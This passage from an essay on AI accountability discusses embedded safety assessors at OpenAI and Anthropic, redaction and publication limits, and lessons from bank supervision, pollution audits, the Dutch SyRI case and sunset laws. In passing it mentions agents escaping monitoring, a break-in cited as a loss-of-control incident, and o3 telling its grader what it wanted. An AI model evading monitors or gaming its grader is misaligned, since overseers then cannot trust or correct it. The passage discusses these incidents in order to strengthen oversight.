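| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
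| Delay | Anthropic can't veto findings, and METR has proposed timely publication | OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish |
| Ending it | Voluntary | Voluntary, with first projects of six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |

OpenAI's limits on conversations would be the most serious obstacle for someone like Sandra Palmen. An engineer who isn't on the approved list can't explain a concern to Apollo without OpenAI finding out. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say that OpenAI refused. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

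Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners and deserves credit for doing this voluntarily. But he points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Checking this is arguably the main job of an assessor inside the company, because outsiders can read a safety framework but can't see whether the company follows it.

Some delay in publishing is reasonable, because assessors who find a way for agents to escape monitoring shouldn't publish it while it still works. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI included time for repairs among its principles for such work. Security researchers who find flaws in software often give the maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, and then publish whether or not the flaws have been fixed. Without such a deadline, a developer can block publication by delaying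 it indefinitely.

Redaction is harder to limit, because the evidence that best shows how dangerous a model is may also help competitors build one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which began before the new arrangement and is separate from it, found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

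Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing what was behind the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Still, METR did not fully endorse the company's account in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

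Assessors also need time. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### What bank examiners and pollution auditors can teach

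Some early evidence suggests that access helps. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and another nonprofit found several faults, which OpenAI says it has fixed. But these arrangements are too new to have much of a record, so the better evidence comes from other industries.

Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) studied American banks that got more attention from supervisors because they were among the largest in their district. These banks made safer loans than similar banks elsewhere and grew just as fast. Yet when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems. METR also has less power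 than bank examiners, since it can only publish its findings and they can recommend penalties backed by law.

Assessors may also be lenient with a company that can replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, and as late as 5 October both were seeking strict control over what assessors could publish, according to The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic then gave METR better terms, but it still reserves the right to approve reports from newer partners.

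How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect how accurately they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment with the state regulator, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) changed this for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

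The gain might be smaller for AI, because a judgement about a model's behaviour is harder to recheck than a chimney reading. But the experiment is still a good argument against letting companies pay assessors directly, and Anthropic seems to agree. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. For now, though, it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to provide assessors, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment for its assessments, but it still depends on companies for access and free use of their models.

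That dependence lets companies withdraw quietly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early 2026 pilot with four developers in which a company could leave silently. Either of the newer arrangements could also lapse if the company stopped cooperating. The FRONTIER Act would make it harder for the largest developers to do without assessors by requiring them to hire licensed ones.

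### Challenging a decision from outside

Even a good assessor examines only what they and the company have agreed on, so someone who thinks a system shouldn't exist needs another way to challenge it.

AI companies have invited the public to take part in some decisions. Anthropic, for example, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, object that the company usually chooses the question, the participants and what to do with the answer in these exercises. They want people outside the company to be able to contest its decisions even when it hasn't invited them to.

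According to Cohen and Suzor, slowing or reversing the erosion requires three things. People must be able to organise, because a group can afford an expert when a single rejected tenant can't. Powers must be separate, so that a company doesn't judge complaints against itself. Challengers also need information from sources other than the organisation they are challenging.

A Dutch case tests these conditions. A 2014 law let the government link up to 17 categories of personal data, such as tax, benefit and housing records, in a system called SyRI. The software flagged people who seemed likely to commit fraud. The authorities had no duty to tell them, and people who didn't know they had been flagged could hardly appeal. But several civil rights groups sued over the law itself, and the country's largest trade union joined them.

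On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to respect for private life. The government had refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, partly because it feared that people would learn to evade them. The court said it could not check how SyRI worked without this information, and it counted the lack of transparency against the government. English courts, by contrast, presumed that Horizon worked.

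The groups that challenged SyRI could organise and had an independent court, but they lacked information about the system. They won anyway because the court counted the government's secrecy against it. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

The SyRI case was a success, though a limited one. It took nearly two years, and in 2024 parliament passed a new data-sharing law that critics called "Super SyRI". Dutch courts were also still rejecting appeals from parents in the childcare benefits scandal during much of the case. Those parents were mostly disputing their own debts under a harsh law. The SyRI claimants challenged the law that authorised the system, and a challenge of that kind can protect people who never find out they were affected.

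Companies can organise too, and usually more easily than tenants. xAI sued to challenge Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced the law before any landlord had to comply. Stronger rights to contest decisions will therefore not always lead to stronger protection. Public authorities can offset some of the companies' advantage by suing on behalf of people who can't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI chose what to disclose to its assessors, but a court can order it to hand over documents.

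### Do legislatures use expiry dates?

A law with an expiry date ends unless legislators vote to renew it, so its supporters have to defend it again. A review clause is weaker, because it usually requires only a report, which legislators can ignore.

The American government's power to collect business records under section 215 of the Patriot Act is a good test of expiry dates. Congress first set the power to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed it several times while most of the public didn't know that the government was using it to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden revealed this in June 2013. When the power next came up for renewal, in June 2015, it lapsed for a day before Congress passed a law ending the bulk collection. The expiry date helped critics because the power would end unless Congress acted, though it took Snowden's leak to expose the problem.

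Britain's emergency law for the coronavirus pandemic was less encouraging. Members of Parliament had to vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. They voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. Each vote covered the whole package, so members could vote against one power only by voting against all of them. The government did drop some powers early, perhaps partly because it had to defend them every six months.

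Regular reviews work better with permanent staff. Colorado passed the first American "sunset" law in 1976, which set dates for agencies to close unless legislators renewed them, and about three dozen states copied the idea. Several later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews seemed to cost more than they saved. Texas kept a commission with its own staff, and its legislature has abolished or merged more than 80 agencies after reviews. This shows that legislators used the process, though not that every decision was good.

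Expiry dates can also end protections. The federal ban on many semi-automatic rifles lapsed in 2004 because Congress had given it ten years and did not renew it. For AI, the effect of an expiry date depends largely on what expires. The three-year limit in the June 2026 draft of the federal AI law applied to its restrictions on states, so a deadlock in Congress would have returned power to the states. But if a duty to test hiring software expired during a deadlock, companies would no longer have to do the testing. Lawmakers who want to preserve accountability should therefore put expiry dates on exemptions and government powers more readily than on duties to the public.

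### Keeping a way out of the contract

A government that wants to end a failing system may find that it can't run the service without it. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025, nearly six years after the High Court exposed the system's faults. It had repeatedly extended Fujitsu's contract while struggling to replace the system.

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) uses the term "retained option value" for the practical freedom to change course after committing to a technology. A clause that lets a hospital cancel its contract is weak evidence of that freedom. Stronger evidence would be that the hospital has already exported its records to another system, kept staff who know how to run it, and set aside money for the move. The law can help with some of this. For instance, the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to let customers switch and was due to ban switching charges from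 January 2027.

Staying able to replace an AI system costs money even if nobody ever does so. Suppose the council whose benefits system wrongly withholds £4 million a year could have spent £500,000 a year on trained staff and regular tests of a replacement, cutting the time needed to switch from three years to six months. Over ten years the preparation would cost £5 million, and if the system failed, claimants would lose £10 million less. On these invented figures, the expected savings to claimants exceed the council's costs only if the chance of such a failure within the decade is above 50 per cent. A council might still pay when the chance is lower, because £100 means more to a tenant facing eviction than to the council, but it could reasonably decline to do so for a minor system.

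### A duty to answer

Palmen's managers had the authority to act on her memo, but nobody required them to reply. Tran calls the missing quality "authoritative corrigibility", an institution's ability to connect a well-supported challenge to a decision that can change what the institution does. It has four parts: a way to record the evidence, access to someone with authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the practical power to carry out a correction.

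An institution can meet the definition without agreeing with every critic. The Dutch tax authority could have rejected Palmen's advice and still met the definition if it had recorded its reasons and let someone outside the chain of command review them. An advisory board of distinguished experts would fail if its reports never reached the people who control the contract.

American transport offers a working example. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order changes. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. The board publishes the replies and tracks what happens. It says that recipients of all kinds have adopted roughly four in five of its recommendations. The duty to reply doesn't fully explain that rate, because some recipients would have made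 the changes anyway and the board may avoid proposals that have no chance. But journalists and grieving families can at least use a public refusal as evidence after the next crash.

AI regulators could adopt the same rule fairly easily. If METR reported that a company's monitoring had missed dangerous behaviour, the company would have to say within a fixed time what it would change and who had decided. Such a rule complements Peterson's three safeguards, which limit access, separate review from operations and speed up appeals. A quick appeal does little for other victims if nobody has to consider what caused the error. The rule would not work by itself against people willing to defend a bad decision in public. Tran also acknowledges that existing international statistics hardly measure whether correction works, so the case for the four parts rests more on reasoning than on data.

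### Can there be too much accountability?

Each of these remedies adds a report, a reviewer or a deadline, and together they can overload the people who have to comply, leaving them less time to fix the problems under review. In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees of Congress. It recommended cutting the number drastically, but Congress largely ignored the advice because committee chairs didn't want to lose jurisdiction.

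Forums can also make incompatible demands. Jonathan Koppell (2005) described "multiple accountabilities disorder" at ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. ICANN tried to satisfy governments, businesses and ordinary users, who had different ideas of what it should answer for, and it pleased few of them. An AI company could face a similar problem if a privacy regulator told it to delete conversations that a safety regulator wanted it to keep.

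Several forums are still sometimes better than one. In Michigan, outside pressure stopped the automated fraud findings after the appeals system had failed to. A sensible response to overload is to share the work. For example, a company could file one incident report that several regulators accept, with each regulator still free to act on it. Tran similarly suggests that American states could agree on common documentation and incident reporting without giving up stronger local protections.

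The kind of forum probably matters more than the number of forums. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed psychological experiments on people who expected to justify their decisions. These people thought more carefully when they didn't know their audience's views and expected it to be well informed and interested in how they had reached their decisions. When they knew what the audience wanted, they tended to supply it, much as o3 did with its grader. So a regulator that always asks for the same form can expect well-written forms, but not necessarily more careful decisions.

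A remedy can become symbolic when its existence is accepted as proof that it works. The judges Edelman studied accepted a complaints procedure as proof of fairness, and a future court might do the same with a certificate from an embedded assessor. Having someone independent repeat a sample of the work is a better test of a review than checking whether it changed the decision, because a careful review may find that the decision was right. Staff of New York's Comptroller rechecked hiring audits that the city's regulator had already reviewed. Researchers in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' pollution readings, and the auditors knew they would. Rechecking a small random share costs much less than adding another full review.

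### Preparing for failures that get through

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that governments need to reform institutions and make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover from it. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects on society to depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

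If organisations adapt to AI slowly, governments have some time to repair appeals bodies and complaint lines before AI transforms everything around them. But courts and regulators are organisations too, and they may adapt more slowly than the companies and agencies they oversee. The housing office that corrected more mistakes each year and still fell behind had this problem.

An advantage of resilience over most other remedies is that it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Michigan seized Grant Bauserman's tax refund while his protest was still unresolved. A rule against collecting a disputed debt before a human has reviewed the case would have protected him even if nobody knew what was wrong with the software. It would also have delayed some payments that people really owed, but so many of the fraud findings were wrong that the delay would have been worth it. To protect people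 who never saw the accusation, the rule would have to cover every debt until someone confirmed that the person accused knew about it.

Such rules work best when the harm is lost money, which a government can pay back. They do less for a tenant who has lost an apartment to someone else, and nothing for a person a dangerous system has killed. Someone has to find the fault before it causes harms like those, so resilience can't replace the assessors or the courts.
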